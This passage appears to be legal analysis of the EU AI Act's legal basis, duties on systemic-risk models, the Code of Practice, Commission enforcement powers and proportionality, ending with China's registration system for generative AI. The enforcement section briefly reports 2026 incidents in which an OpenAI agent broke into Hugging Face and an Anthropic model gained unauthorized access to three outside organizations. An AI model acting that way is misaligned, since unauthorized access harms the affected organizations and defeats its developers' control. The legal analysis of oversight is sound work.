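In 1998 the EU banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship under the same power. Germany challenged the ban, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled it in 2000 (*Germany v Parliament and Council*, C-376/98, known as the Tobacco Advertising case). The judges held that the EU has no general power to regulate the market. A measure must actually remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, and differences between national laws are not enough to justify it. A ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines could have met that test because magazines cross borders, but banning them on hotel ashtrays and parasols did not make trade easier. The treaty also barred the EU from harmonizing health laws as such, and the Court would not let lawmakers use the market power to get around that restriction.

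Protecting people can still be a major reason for a market rule. In *Vodafone* (C-58/08, 2010), phone companies challenged an EU cap on the price of mobile calls made abroad, which had averaged €1.15 a minute. The Court upheld the cap because national governments under public pressure would probably have imposed conflicting caps, and it accepted consumer protection as an aim. In *Philip Morris* (C-547/14, 2016), it upheld a ban on menthol cigarettes and a rule that health warnings cover 65 percent of the pack. Once national rules diverge or are likely to, EU lawmakers may make health the deciding factor in choosing a common rule.

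The AI Act's legal basis looks secure by these standards. Developers sell the same models across the EU, and national rules were already starting to diverge. For example, Italy's privacy regulator got ChatGPT blocked there for about a month in 2023. Article 114 can also support an emergency order to restrict a product, since in 2014 the Court upheld an EU agency's power under that article to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall).

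Marušić, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the EU once used Article 114 mainly to open markets and now uses it to build a regulated market that embeds public values. That makes the article a less certain basis for rules with little connection to trade. A pause on research, or a rule for a model a company never offers to anyone, would be much easier to challenge than the current Act. The EU would have to show that differing national rules on such work distort competition. National security is also the member states' responsibility, and the Act exempts military uses.

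### Duties on the largest models

The Act's strictest duties for developers cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk." The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires a significant impact on the EU market, due to the model's reach or to foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. This flexibility, which the fixed American thresholds lack, addresses much of the complaint that a compute threshold is arbitrary.

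The developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behavior
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

None of this requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. A recital, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release and lets developers use internal or outside testers. Recitals help judges interpret a law but don't create duties themselves.

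### The legal status of the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how good an evaluation has to be. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 after consulting companies and others, supplies much of the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model, with a short extension in some cases. They also agree to report incidents within set deadlines, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach like the theft of model weights. Unlike the American state laws, the Code treats such a theft as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt.

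Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The Code is voluntary. Under *Article 55*, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance." A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, but one that follows the Code is not, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. That regulation, the Digital Omnibus, also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Signing the Code still benefits a company, because the Commission must consider commitments made under it when setting a fine.

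### Inspecting, withdrawing and fining

The European Commission can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first suspecting that the developer broke the law. *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and ask for source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for the weights and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They may also require the developer to stop logging the officials' activity.

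Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is called a request, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, and €15 million is the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

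Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to mitigate risks only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern." Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate." A court would probably read a stricter standard into that clause, since a recall harms a developer more than mitigation does.

The implementing regulation adds an emergency power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission may keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that its developer broke the Act. This power may be open to legal challenge, because the Act authorized the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and EU judges don't let an implementing rule add to the law it implements. By contrast, lawmakers put the equivalent emergency power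 over online platforms in the Digital Services Act itself. The Commission could cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court found that it had an implied power to take interim measures in competition cases. It could also argue that it already has the power to restrict models and is only using it sooner. The outcome is uncertain, but lawmakers could settle the question by writing the emergency power into the Act.

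Before being fined, a developer receives the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply. It also gets access to the file, but can see part of it only through outside lawyers and experts. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can challenge other orders too, and when it does, it can argue that the Act itself is invalid. Suing does not suspend an order unless a judge agrees to suspend it.

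### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus left these duties and powers almost unchanged. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, which should include the leading developers' own chatbots. For those systems the office can make a company's promises binding, impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, and enter and seal business premises, whereas the articles on models give it no right of entry.

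The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking by their models when its powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that officials could recall models "in extreme cases." Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls this the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission had announced no fine or recall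 by early December.

Two of the incidents have raised doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In July, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and in the other case an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Still, the AI Office asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports.

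The companies could rely on Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as its use, and that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission's position is strong if the model was already on sale in the EU and weaker if it was an unreleased prototype. Even a prototype's escape would be evidence about how well the company controls the models it sells.

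### Business freedom and proportionality

In Europe, a developer's most direct claim would rest on the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognizes, rather than on free speech, as in America. The Charter also protects expression, but a European court is less likely than an American one to treat a safety report mainly as speech.

Under Article 52 of the Charter, a limit on a right must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be proportionate, which judges usually decide in this order:

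1. Does the measure pursue a legitimate aim?
2. Can it help achieve that aim?
3. Is there a less burdensome measure that would work as well?
4. Is the burden out of proportion to the benefit?

EU judges give lawmakers wide discretion on complex economic and technical questions, and often ask only whether a measure is manifestly inappropriate. This test is lenient, but judges do consider alternatives to the measure, which American courts don't do under rational basis review.

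*Sky Österreich* (C-283/11, 2013) shows how little protection Article 16 can give. Sky had paid millions of euros for exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League soccer. EU law let other broadcasters use clips of up to 90 seconds in news programs and pay only the extra cost of giving them access to the signal, which in Sky's case was nothing. The Court upheld the rule. It reasoned that Sky could still sell its rights, so the essence of its freedom to conduct a business was intact. Making rivals share the cost of the rights would have burdened Sky less, but it might have kept some of them from showing the clips at all, and the Court held that the public's interest in information outweighed Sky's loss. It added that governments may interfere with business freedom in a broad range of ways.

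An approval law needs clear criteria, however. In *AGET Iraklis* (C-201/15, 2016), a Greek cement company wanted to close a plant, but Greek law let officials block mass layoffs after considering the labor market, the company's situation and the national economy. The Court accepted that a state may review layoffs in advance, but it rejected this law partly because the criteria were so vague that employers could not tell when officials would refuse. An EU law that let officials block any model "contrary to the public interest" would have the same defect.

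### Acting before the science is settled

European lawmakers can also rely on the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures while the science is uncertain. American law has no equivalent general principle.

*Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99, 2002) is the leading case on how much evidence this takes. Pfizer was the only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU withdrew the drug's authorization because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. Pfizer sued and lost, even though the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk.

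The EU's lower court held that officials may act before a danger is fully proved, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk or conjecture. They must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as circumstances allow from independent, competent experts. They may depart from the experts' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. In this case, officials had relied partly on evidence in the expert committee's own report and on recent Danish research. The court also expected officials to weigh costs and benefits.

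Officials could justify action against cyberattacks and biological weapons more easily than action against a complete loss of control, as under *Ethyl*, the American decision on leaded gasoline. The incidents of 2026 make loss of control more than conjecture, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. They are probably enough evidence to require tests, though perhaps not to ban a whole class of models.

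### Testing a duty to evaluate before release

If the EU rewrote Article 55 to expressly require developers to finish their evaluation before release, the legal basis would be clear. Public safety is a legitimate aim, and the essence of business freedom would be intact because developers could still sell their models.

The tests can be a suitable measure without being perfect, because finding some dangerous abilities helps. A developer could object that they don't work, since a model may behave differently once people use it. This objection would be stronger against a particular test that had repeatedly missed dangerous abilities.

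The main dispute would be over whether a milder measure would work as well. Voluntary testing is milder but doesn't bind a company that refuses. Fines and lawsuits after an accident come too late for people already harmed. Testing just after release might work as well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers and starts with few users, but not for a model whose weights are published. A law could therefore allow a limited release of hosted models during testing.

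The burden seems modest. If the tests cost €10 million, a developer with €10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, and could run many of the tests while still developing the model. For a startup with €20 million in revenue, the same tests would cost half its revenue, so the law might need to allow small companies cheaper methods. A court would very probably uphold the duty. A fixed six-month wait for every model would be much harder to justify, because it would delay models that had already passed the tests.

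### China's registration system

China regulates generative AI services before launch, with a strong emphasis on political content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures in July 2023. These require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that can influence opinion or mobilize people. The measures exempt research and internal use, so a company could train a dangerous model without having to meet these requirements.

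Companies must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine state power, discrimination, and other harms. A 2024 technical document set numerical thresholds for these duties. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list, but no more than 5 percent of those on a list it should answer, so it can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had registered 302 services.

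A duty to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, followed in November by a national standard based on the 2024 document. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendment gives the regulator a firmer statutory basis but adds few specific duties.

China calls the process registration, but officials test the service and can withhold registration, so it works much like a license. The label matters because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licenses through their own rules. An American or European court might treat the process as a license despite its name. Chinese courts can review an individual order, but they cannot strike down a ministry's rules or annul a law as unconstitutional. The cyberspace regulator is also an office of the Communist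 Party, which judges are unlikely to defy. A company whose service fails the test therefore has little choice but to change it and try again.
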